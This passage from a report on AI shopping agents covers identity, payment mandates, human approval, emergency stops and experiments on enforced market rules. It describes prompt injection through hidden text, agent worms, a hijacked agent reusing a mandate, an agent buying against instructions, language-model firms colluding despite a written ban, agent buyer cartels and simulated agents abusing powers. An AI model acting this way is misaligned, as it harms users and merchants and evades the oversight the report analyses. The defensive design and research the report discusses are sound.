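| OIDC-A | One author's proposal, September 2025 | Agent identity and delegation |
| Permission across a chain of companies | No production-ready standard in April 2026 | Tracing an action back to a person |

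Drafts can change at any time, which creates work for early adopters. Web Bot Auth has already changed how requests specify the key directory's location, and some systems still use the old form.

Cloudflare is trying to fill the largest gap. In November 2026 it announced a coalition that will take proposals on delegation to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that it hadn't named the members. Cloudflare argues that sites could once block services that hid their users, but that blocking will stop working when most traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare sells tools for managing that traffic, so it gains if websites accept this argument.

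### Privacy

The strongest objection to these designs is that they create records of what people do. If an OpenID provider such as Google verifies a user's agent at every shop, it can learn where the agent goes and build a detailed profile of the user. South and colleagues acknowledge this as a serious drawback of their own proposal. The records could also reveal sensitive activity, such as visiting a clinic's website or contacting a journalist. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people whose names leak.

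Permanent IDs could also make prompt injection more dangerous. Someone who steals a log of agents' activity could use the IDs to find the users worth robbing and the websites their agents visit most, then plant hidden instructions on those sites.

One reply is to disclose less. An OpenID provider can give each shop a different code for the same user, so that two shops can't compare their records, but the provider still sees both. Verifiable credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, can reduce the provider's role. An issuer signs several facts about a user, and the agent shows a merchant only the ones the merchant needs. A shop that sells alcohol could learn that the customer is old enough without learning their name. The standard is less mature than OpenID Connect in practical matters such as cancelling a credential, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two.

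Personhood credentials, which Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, disclose even less. An issuer confirms that the holder is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder's agent can then prove that it acts for a real person without revealing who. This would make it much harder for one fraudster to pose as a thousand customers, although some people might sell or lend their credentials. The credential wouldn't help the merchant collect an unpaid bill, because it can't be traced to a name.

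Web Bot Auth mostly avoids the problem by identifying companies, and its draft warns against keys that belong to individual people. As a result, the merchant can't use it to find out whom the agent is acting for.

No technique completely removes the conflict between privacy and accountability. A merchant can't sue a user whose name nobody can recover, but if an intermediary can recover it, a hacker or an abusive government might too. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. An agent that only compares printer prices doesn't need a legal identity, and a merchant who has been paid in full has little need to know the buyer's name. The case for binding is much stronger when an agent buys on credit or can cause losses larger than any payment it makes in advance.

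## Designs for transactions, oversight and undoing harm

Even when the merchant knows who is accountable for the user's agent, the agent still has to find a printer, agree on terms and pay. If it makes a mistake, someone has to notice, stop it and repair the damage.

### Using tools through MCP

A language model without tools can only suggest what to do. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, points out that the user then has to carry out each step by hand, while the model guesses at the results. MCP lets the model act through other companies' software instead. The user's application contains an MCP client, and the shop runs an MCP server. In the printer sale, they could work together as follows:

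1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server sends each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs.
2. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client gives to the model.

Suppose the first tool creates a shopping basket and returns its number, B47. To add a printer, the client could send this message, which omits some required details, such as the version of the protocol:

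```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_item",
    "arguments": {"basket_id": "B47", "item": "printer", "quantity": 1}
  }
}
```

The result might be that the basket now contains one printer for $190.

The message repeats the basket number because of a change in the July 2026 version of MCP, which Granados still described as the latest in September. Servers used to keep track of each conversation, so a client's later requests had to reach the same copy of the server. Now each request contains everything any copy needs to handle it. The project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the model passes a basket number from one call to the next. The new version also standardizes the names of labels that let companies trace one call through several systems. These labels could help someone investigate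 a bad order if each company keeps its records and shares them.

A server can also pause and ask for input, such as confirmation that the user wants to delete three files. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. A shop could use this to ask whether the user really wants ten printers. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification only recommends keeping a human in the loop and doesn't prescribe how, so the shop can't tell whether a person gave the answer or the client's software agreed automatically.

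### Handing over a task through A2A

MCP is built around functions that a service can list in advance, so it is an awkward way to describe a merchant's agent that discusses what the customer needs and plans its own work. A2A is a protocol for handing tasks to such an agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version, which the project froze in March 2026.

The user's agent first downloads the merchant's agent card from a fixed address on the shop's domain. The card lists who provides the agent, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The user's agent sends a message asking for a printer under $200 that can arrive by Friday, and the merchant's agent opens a task. The task's status might go from "submitted" to "working", then to "input required" while the merchant's agent waits to hear whether the user needs colour, and then to "completed". The result, called an artifact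 in A2A, could be a quotation for a $190 printer.

In A2A, a task status of "completed" means only that the merchant's agent has reported finishing. As with FIPA's contract net, the protocol doesn't check the report. If the user's agent then tries to cancel the task, it gets an error. Cancelling the purchase itself is up to the merchant.

A2A and MCP complement each other because A2A keeps each agent's internal workings hidden from the other, and agents can use MCP within those workings. The user's agent can see the card, the messages, the status and the result, but not the merchant's model, memory or tools. The merchant's agent might use MCP to look up stock and delivery dates, and the user's agent might use it to check when someone will be at home. Keeping these workings hidden protects trade secrets, but neither side can use A2A to find out whether the other's agent has good safeguards.

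Two companies that support A2A may still fail to connect, because an agent that offers only version 1.0 rejects requests from software written for version 0.3. For now, a merchant who wants to reach everyone has to offer both versions.

### Paying with signed mandates

Neither protocol gives the user's bank evidence of what the user agreed to. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a panel at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed the problem that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of the user's permission. Its adoption was at "early pilots" in July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*, a page in a software vendor's guide to standards for agents.

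AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. Two are the shopping agent and the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money for the merchant. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. It must not use a language model, because a model could garble what the user is about to sign. One company may play several or all of these roles.

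There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate tells the credential provider, the card network and the processor what it may pay. If the user is present, they can simply approve the final basket. The protocol does more when the user is away. Suppose the user wants a printer as soon as one costs less than $200:

1. The agent repeats the task back to the user as a set of conditions, such as one colour printer, at most $200, before Friday.
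2. The user approves the conditions on the trusted surface, perhaps with a fingerprint. This creates "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
3. Two days later the agent finds a printer for $190. The merchant signs a description of the order and its price.
4. The agent creates "closed" mandates for exactly this order and signs them with its own key.
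5. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the user's conditions. If they match, it releases a means of payment for this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the order with the conditions in the checkout mandate, and its processor collects the money.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Conventional software must make these comparisons, even at companies that otherwise rely on AI agents, so hidden text that tricks the shopping agent can't bypass the $200 limit. According to AP2's overview, a merchant that finds the conditions too vague can require the user to come back and confirm.

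The merchant gets better evidence than a login would provide. It can prove that the user approved certain conditions, that the agent named in them accepted this order, and that the order met the conditions. A delegation token like the one South and colleagues proposed would prove the user's permission, but AP2 also ties that permission to one basket at one price.

The protocol still relies on the agent to follow the rule that it must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule and order a $190 printer from each of two shops. Both orders would meet the conditions, and neither shop would know about the other order. The credential provider is in the best position to notice, because both payments need its approval. Having the mandate expire soon, as the specification recommends, also limits the damage.

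### Settling a dispute

If the user complains, an investigator can collect the two mandates and the two receipts and check that they all refer to the same signed order. This settles some disputes more completely than others:

| Complaint | What the records can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered ten printers for $2,000 | The order broke the user's limit, and certain companies accepted it anyway | How those companies should share the loss |
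| The $190 printer doesn't fit on the desk | The order met every condition the user approved | Whether the agent left out something the user had asked for |
| The wrong printer arrived | Which model the merchant promised | What was in the box |
| The user never approved anything | Whether the approval came from the user's key | Whether a thief was holding the user's phone |

AP2 provides evidence for settling disputes, but its specification doesn't cover how to settle them, so card networks' existing procedures will probably decide most cases for now. PayPal expects accountability to fall on real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and not on the agent. That list omits the agent's developer, although a badly made agent may cause the dispute.

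Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a harder case. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop recorded an order from the user's account, the agent's provider recorded the instruction not to buy, and the payment service recorded the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for other purchases.

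A shop that required AP2's mandates should have refused this order, because the user hadn't signed a permission to buy. But AP2 doesn't cover how an agent turns a request into conditions, so the user's original words may still exist only in the provider's records. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents with authority to act for users to keep records of what they do. According to Fortune, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting different companies' records.

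Mastercard and Google have designed Verifiable Intent, a format for such evidence. Card issuers, networks and merchants could each check the evidence without relying on one company's private logs, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that now looks after AP2.

### Escrow, smart contracts and facts about the world

A mandate helps the merchant get paid but doesn't make the merchant deliver. Escrow gives the merchant a reason to deliver by releasing the $190 only once the printer has arrived. A smart contract is a program that can replace the escrow company. The user's agent writes the contract and puts it on a blockchain, and the merchant's agent reads the code before shipping. Chan and colleagues note that two people could do the same, so agents need no new version of the technology.

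The program can't detect whether the printer was delivered, so it needs an outside source of facts, which programmers call an oracle. The courier could be one, but a delivery scan proves only that a parcel arrived, not what was in it. The buyer knows what was in it but could lie to get the printer for free. An independent inspector would be more reliable but might cost more than the merchant earns on the sale.

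A common compromise is to release the money when any two of the buyer, the merchant and an arbitrator agree. The arbitrator is then needed only when the buyer and merchant disagree. But both must trust the arbitrator, as they would an ordinary escrow company, so the smart contract adds little to this sale. A smart contract is more useful when the goods are also on the blockchain, because it can then confirm delivery itself.

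Commitment devices can also help larger groups. In an assurance contract, such as a Kickstarter fundraising campaign, people pledge money and pay only if the total reaches a target. Suppose 100 offices own the same model of discontinued printer, and a programmer offers to write new software for $1,000. The software is worth $20 to each office. If every office's agent pledges $10, the project goes ahead and each office gains $10. If one agent refuses, the project fails and nobody pays, so an agent can't lose by pledging.

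The result holds only if every pledge is needed. If 150 offices own the printer, 100 pledges are still enough, and an office that lets the others pay gains $20 instead of $10. If too many agents reason this way, the project fails.

Making commitments easier also makes bad ones easier. An agent that has misunderstood its user could lock the user's money into a project the user doesn't want. Cartels are a risk among buyers as well as sellers. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent told only to find the lowest price might form a cartel by agreeing with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount.

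Some devices are also easy to escape. If a developer modifies an agent so that it will always keep a promise, the user can still switch the agent off before it does. Escrow doesn't have this weakness, because a third party already holds the money.

### Separate channels for agents

A shop could create an agent channel by building a separate interface, such as an MCP server. Alternatively, internet providers could give agents their own block of addresses. To attract agents, the shop could allow more requests per minute through this channel than on its ordinary website.

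Separation is most useful in an emergency. Researchers have built "worms" for AI agents, which are texts or images that hijack an agent and make it pass them on to other agents. If a worm reached the shop, the shop could close its agent channel and people could still buy printers. Wi-Fi routers offer guest networks for a similar reason, and some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks so that an intruder in one can't reach the others.

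A channel built for agents also gives attackers fewer places to hide instructions than a web page full of images and invisible text, though a product description could still contain hidden instructions. The shop could set rules for the channel, such as requiring an agent ID or allowing an hour to reverse any order. Ordinary programs might use the channel too, but this would do little harm because the same rules would apply to them.

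All these benefits shrink if many agents stay on the ordinary website. Closing the channel wouldn't stop those agents from spreading a worm, and records of the channel's traffic wouldn't include what they did.

The main drawback is that a shop able to tell agents apart can also favour some of them. It might give faster answers or better prices to the agents of a company that pays it commission, and slow down the rest. Some unequal treatment is sensible, since an agent with a record of fraud deserves more checks than one without. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a shop is treating agents differently for security or because of a business deal.

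AP2's overview warns that without a common protocol, large retailers might build connections only for particular agents. A user's agent might then work at only some shops, and small merchants might be unable to afford a separate connection for each kind of agent. Companies including Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are developing an open standard for personal agents' dealings with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). A shared standard should make it cheaper to serve every agent, but it won't by itself prevent favouritism, because a shop could comply fully and still turn away a competitor's agents.

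### Pausing an action for approval

When an oversight layer flags an action, the reviewer can reject it or give the agent more information. The reviewer is often the user, but could be an employer or another AI system. If an agent gets stuck, a short answer from the reviewer can save it from starting again. The record of approvals can help establish who was responsible for a harmful action. An insurer could use the record of rejections to estimate how reliable an agent is.

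A spending limit alone leaves many decisions to the agent. The $190 printer, for instance, might come with an ink subscription that renews every month. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard for recording the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and pausing riskier choices until a person approves them.

People soon stop paying attention if these requests come too often. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor flags 9 of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives about 509 alerts, of which only 9 are for harmful actions. After a few dozen false alarms, most people would start clicking "approve" without reading. Chan and colleagues add that people tend to trust automated systems too readily and may ignore alerts that are hard to understand.

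In this example, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the tenth harmful action. If the monitor flagged only 0.5% of harmless actions, it would raise about 59 alerts, and roughly one in seven would be real.

A designer can also have the agent ask the user only when the answer is worth the interruption. Suppose reading a request takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, the user spots every mistake, and a mistake costs the full price of the item. Asking about a $200 purchase is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.25%, and asking about a $5 purchase is worthwhile if it is above 10%. An irreversible mistake may cost far more than the item's price, which justifies asking more often.

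AI systems can review the less important cases, and may eventually notice problems better than people do. But AI review costs money. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company's planned safeguards would need a lot of computing power. TechSpot reports estimates that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce output. To save money, a company could choose a weaker monitor, and customers might not notice until something went wrong.

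Customers want agents they can control, but companies have less reason to offer controls that reduce their income. Chan and colleagues compare this to social media, where companies haven't given users detailed control over how sensational their feeds are. An AI company that earned commissions on purchases might likewise be slow to let users restrict what its agent buys.

### Reports from agents

An oversight layer protects the people on one side of a transaction, but not the next visitor to a product page with hidden text. An incident-reporting system would let an agent that finds such text send a warning with the page's address, the time, a copy of the text and the ID of the merchant's agent, if it has one.

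Agents could become useful for reporting AI incidents because they take part in so many transactions. Their reports would matter most for agents that people run on their own computers, since no hosting company can monitor those agents and their counterparties may be the only ones who see what they do. When Chan and colleagues wrote, however, existing AI incident reporting schemes collected information only from people.

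Agents can also write convincing false reports quickly. A fraudster might send thousands to distract investigators from a real incident or to damage an honest competitor. The system could accept reports only from agents that prove a real person is behind them, though this would exclude some honest witnesses. A report that quotes hidden instructions could also mislead an AI system that sorts reports, so that system should be able only to sort them.

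Companies may not want to report their own agents' failures because it could damage their reputation. Aviation uses confidential reporting for this reason, and this helps the whole industry learn from mistakes. But confidentiality does little to help victims get compensation, and Chan and colleagues think accountability will probably require government involvement.

Collecting reports is also pointless if nobody has to act on them, as with the complaints to TRUSTe. Several civil society groups keep databases of AI incidents, but when Chan and colleagues wrote, no government or industry body had committed to responding to them.

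### Emergency stops

A company that runs agents on its own computers can cut off the model that produces their decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI described such a system for its research. According to its *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alarm or, in more serious cases, pauses the job by sending its number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI wants to eliminate, arises because that software keeps temporary copies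 of earlier permissions.

If 1,000 agent instances each took an action every five seconds, they could take 7,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the last one stopped. Those 35 seconds also begin only when a person or the monitor decides to act. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's targets in August were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. In cases that need human judgement, noticing and deciding could therefore take far longer than stopping the agents.

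If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the affected jobs stop. A research laboratory can tolerate the interruptions this cautious design causes, but a payment network would find that harder. If every shop refused agents whenever a registry was offline, one fault could halt agents' purchases across a whole country.

No single switch like this could stop the printer sale, because the two agents run on different companies' computers. Several parties could each stop part of it. The bank can block the card, the merchant can close its agent channel, and under Hadfield's proposal a government could revoke an agent's registration.

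### Reversing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the orders it has already placed. Cancelling them takes a rollback, which requires both a way to reverse the action and a way to request the reversal. Chan and colleagues mention software that returns an agent's system to an earlier saved state, which can restore the user's deleted files but can't bring back a parcel that has already shipped.

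How much a rollback can repair depends on what has happened in the meantime:

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered ten printers, which haven't shipped | Cancel the order | The merchant's wasted time |
| Ordered ten printers, which have arrived | Return and refund | The cost of shipping and opened boxes |
| Paid a fraudster who has withdrawn the money | Compensation from a bank or insurer | A loss that someone else now bears |
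| Gave the user's address and card details to a fake shop | A new card and a warning | The fraudster still knows the address |
| Injured someone while controlling a robot | Medical care and compensation | The injury |

A delay can make some actions easier to reverse. If a merchant waits an hour before packing an agent's order, a mistake is easy to correct during that hour. The same delay would not help with private information, because the user loses control of it as soon as someone reads it. Leaks and physical injuries have to be handled mainly through prevention.

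Rollbacks can also make trade easier. Two users might let their agents do business on the condition that an independent monitor can reverse the deal if one agent manipulated the other. Governments sometimes require reversals that merchants resist. US law, for example, lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

Easy reversal can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a user's agent orders the wrong printer 2% of the time. Checking each order takes $1 worth of the user's time and prevents every such mistake. If the user can't return a $200 printer, mistakes cost an average of $4 per unchecked order (2% of $200), so checking is worthwhile. If the merchant must take back any printer for free, the user has no reason to check. The merchant might then lose $100 on each return, for shipping and an opened box, which averages $2 per order, twice the cost of checking.

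Developers also have less reason to build a good oversight layer if a rollback can undo their agent's mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of the loss. In the example, a fee of more than $50 per reversal would make checking worthwhile again, since 2% of $50 is $1. A fixed monthly premium would not, because careless and careful users would pay the same.

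A fee would be unfair, however, if the merchant had planted the hidden text that caused the order. The merchant should then bear the whole cost, which would also remove the profit from planting it. Someone would first have to establish that the text was there and that it had misled the agent, perhaps by having an auditor examine the agent's records.

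## Experiments comparing better rules with better models

Shared systems for identity, payment and oversight might work as intended and still prevent less harm than better agents would. Controlled experiments can compare the two, because a researcher can repeat a task with a different model or different rules and keep everything else fixed. In these experiments, researchers often use "institution" to mean a set of rules, enforced outside the agents, on what agents may see, report or do.

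### When a weaker model with rules does better

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, made the most direct comparison. The main measure is called the crossover:

crossover = (score of a weaker model with rules) − (score of a stronger model without them)

A positive crossover means that adding the rules to the weaker model helped more than switching to the stronger one. Where possible, both systems make the same number of model calls, so an advantage from the rules can't come just from extra attempts.

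Rules also add steps to a task, and the extra steps might improve the answers by themselves. Han therefore ran control versions that kept the steps but broke the signal the rule depends on. In one task, for example, public credentials determined which agent handled which evidence. In the broken version the credentials no longer showed who was an expert. A rule gets credit only for the difference:

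credit = (gain from the valid rule) − (gain from the broken rule)

If a valid rule raises accuracy by 50 percentage points and the broken version raises it by 10, the effect attributed to the rule is 40 points.

One of the tasks is a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. A card might rule out answers K and E, and no single card is enough to solve the puzzle. The system with rules used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It worked as follows:

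1. Four copies of the model each received four different cards.
2. Each copy wrote down its clues in a fixed format.
3. The system compared every clue with the card it came from and admitted only valid ones.
4. The admitted clues went into a shared table.
5. A final call to the model read the table and gave the answer.

The comparison system used Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, with the same cards and the same number of calls but no shared table. Over 50 trials, the small model with the table was right every time, 58 percentage points more often than the large model without it (95% interval 44 to 72).

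The result depended on how many clues the models contributed. The system was right 26% of the time when three copies of the small model had only two cards each, and 96% of the time when they had four cards each, including some duplicates.

So the large model lost mainly because it often lacked the clues it needed, which better reasoning can't supply. Someone who owned all 16 cards could have given them to one good model and might not have needed the rules. Separate companies often can't pool their information this way. In the printer sale, the bank may know that a payment card is stolen, and other shops may know whether the buyer's agent has cheated before. The merchant's agent can't work out either fact by reasoning alone.

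Rules also helped when some of the information was false. In one task, some reports in a shared pool were invalid. A system that checked each report against its source was right every time, while one that made the same number of calls without checking was always wrong. In another task, several agents repeated the same misleading cue, as fake customers might, and the small model with checks beat the 70B model by 68 points.

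The checks had to test whether a report was true, not just whether it was correctly formatted. When Han inserted a false report in the correct format, a system that checked reports against their sources was 50 percentage points more accurate than one that checked only the format. A registry that accepts any completed application would have the same weakness as the format-only system.

### When rules add nothing

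Han also simulated agents that could lie for private gain. Auditing 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was 13.5 percentage points higher than that of a group whose members had better information but faced no audits. When audits couldn't distinguish lies from honest reports, sanctions of any size produced no gain, just as deposits don't work when nobody can detect defection. The gain was exactly zero because of how the simulation works.

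Han put real Llama and Mistral models in a similar position, and they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, with or without audits. That is good news about those models in that setting, but because they never lied, the experiment couldn't show whether audits deter lying. The evidence that audits work against strategic lying therefore comes entirely from simulated agents.

Some rules also became redundant when the model improved. Han tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three tasks: tracking records that changed, using credentials to find experts, and dealing with misleading reports. Valid rules helped it no more than broken ones on any task. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do part of what the rules did without needing them, while DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from them. With only ten trials per task, Han could have missed a small benefit for Claude.

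This supports the objection that better agents will need fewer rules, but only for rules an agent can replace by carefully reading information it already has. The model had all the raw information in these three tasks, but often lacked it in the card task. Similarly, a better shopping agent might learn to spot an outdated price without help, but it can't see a merchant's bank account.

Trained software can replace a hand-written rule too. Han compared ways of selecting passages to answer questions that require several facts. A rule based on links between people and places found 13.5 points more of the necessary evidence than a keyword search did, but a trained ranking model beat the rule by 7 points. Finding more evidence didn't clearly lead to more correct answers.

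### A written ban and an enforced one

Developers can write rules into an agent's instructions, which takes much less work than building a system to enforce them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two approaches in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of each of two products to make.

The market follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity of it that both firms make. If each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm, standard theory predicts that competing firms will each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices will be about $63, and each firm will earn about $1,444 a round.

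The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of the product it can produce more cheaply and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could earn another $200 in a single round by making 20 units of its rival's product, so the arrangement lasts only if neither does. Lin and colleagues found that language models divided the market this way without instructions to collude and without exchanging messages.

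Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions included a written ban. In the third, an ordinary program checked the published quantities for signs of collusion. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in extreme cases it suspended a firm. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, and a 35% fine would be $630. On average, that fine would outweigh the gain if the program caught the firms more than about 56% of the time.

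| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Without rules, the average scores for the six combinations of models ranged from 2.80 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered all six averages, by between 0.86 and 1.73, so in this market it mattered more than the choice among these models. But the three models tested, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are all fast and inexpensive. A much stronger model might have followed the written ban, or found a better way around the enforced rules.

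The outcome measure has a more serious problem. The program fined firms for specialising in one product and for dominating a product's sales, and the researchers used the same two patterns to score collusion. The firms also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring, so they may have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that collusion became less rewarding, but the fines account for some of that fall.

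The program also had to keep intervening. It acted in 81 of the 90 simulations, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. Two real shops would accept such fines only if they were forced to by law or by a marketplace they couldn't afford to leave.

### Varying the model and the rules together

Comparing the effects of rules and models fairly requires varying both in the same experiment. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) does this with a market of four buyers and four sellers. The buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result is three trades, worth (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. A market's efficiency is the share of this 120 that the agents achieve.

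Four models each traded under five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches buyers with sellers. In posted-offer and posted-bid markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or passes. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and accept an existing offer or make a new one. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs agents at random and each names one price.

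| Efficiency (%) | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

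Gemini scored 100% in the call market but only 35.2% in the continuous double auction. Average scores differed by 32 points between the best and worst market designs, and by 24 points between the best and worst models. On this measure, the rules mattered about as much as the model, or slightly more.

But neither average predicts individual results well. In a simple breakdown, market design accounts for 32% of the variation among the 20 scores and the model accounts for 22%. The other 46% comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly under particular rules, along with some chance variation. Someone running Gemini in a continuous double auction could gain about 54 points by switching to GPT-5, or about 65 by switching to a call market.

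Efficiency also doesn't measure how buyers and sellers divide the gains from trade. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains with posted offers and 14.3% with posted bids. In both cases, the side that named the prices did worse. A company that chooses the protocol for agents' purchases could therefore shift money between shoppers and merchants without changing anyone's agent.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the rules and the models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each model to maximise its own points. The scores below are averages over all six models, scaled so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 100 the result if everyone cooperates.

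| Rules | How they work | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7 |
| Reputation, with partners' full history | Agents also learn whom their partner dealt with, and how those agents had behaved | 23 |
| Reputation, simple | Agents change partners but see each partner's recent actions | 32 |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing and remember recent rounds | 59 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator choose for them, according to a plan they know in advance | 70 |
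| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be rational under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. The large differences in the results therefore come from how the models used the rules. More information even made reputation less effective, which matters for anyone designing a public record of agents' behaviour.

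The models also differed widely under the same rules. With mediation, GPT-4o averaged 24 and one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 87. But GPT-4o with contracts scored 45, more than the best model's 14 without any rules. This resembles Han's crossover, though the comparison is harder to interpret because an agent's score also depends on how its opponents respond to the rules.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually switched to whichever model scored best. The average score fell to 2 without rules, but rose to at least 99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. So competition between better agents made the rules work better, at least in simple games where the software enforced every contract perfectly and no agent could falsely claim to have kept one.

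Other experiments varied how agents work together inside a single organisation. They are less relevant to shared protocols, but they also show that the best rules depend on the model. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised teams of agents into structures modelled on seven historical governments and gave each team the same tasks. A structure based on China's Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, was the best for MiniMax M2.5 (88.2% success) and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash (27.2%). The models' averages across structures ranged from 23.5% to 64.4%. The structures' averages differed less, from about 36% to 61%, so the model mattered more in this experiment.

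Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, reached a different conclusion with simulated governments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules or abused its powers in 10% of simulations under a structure with distributed authority and collective oversight, and in 80% under one modelled loosely on the US federal system. Failure rates for Claude and GPT-5 mini under the same structure differed by 5 to 48 percentage points. But one small model, Qwen3.5-4b, failed in every simulation under every structure. Another language model judged what counted as a failure, so these figures are less reliable than counts of trades or correct answers.

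All this work builds on simpler tests of whether rules help at all. Fei and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents shared a limited resource, as evidence that such agents need explicit rules to cooperate. The later experiments suggest that this conclusion is too general, because the same rules can help one model and hinder another.

### Replacing the agents' minds

A rule that operates outside the agents should still work with different agents. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated settlement where agents draw water, dig ore and haul goods. A program checks each attempted action against the state of the world, records valid actions in a ledger, and refuses the others with a reason. Agents cannot write in the ledger directly.

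The original agents were conventional programs. Marsden and colleagues disabled parts of them, killed and restarted them in the middle of tasks, gave them false information, and finally replaced them with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Five properties held throughout:

- There was only one accepted history of events.
- The program refused every invalid action and gave a reason.
- Agents could recover their duties from the ledger after a restart.
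- The program never accepted the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete.

Almost everything else changed. In a quiet week, the original agents completed 16 to 18 valid actions and the language model completed 321 to 429, partly because it acted whenever something happened instead of following a schedule. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents retried about 41 times per run, while the language model stopped after one to three tries.

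An obvious objection is that the five properties held by construction, because the researchers wrote the program to refuse invalid actions. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and it is still worth testing them under stress. This reply is fair for the properties that the experiments put under stress. For example, agents that believed a false report tried to act on it 5,455 times, and the program refused every attempt. The experiments did not test the last property, because all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have finished a duty were true.

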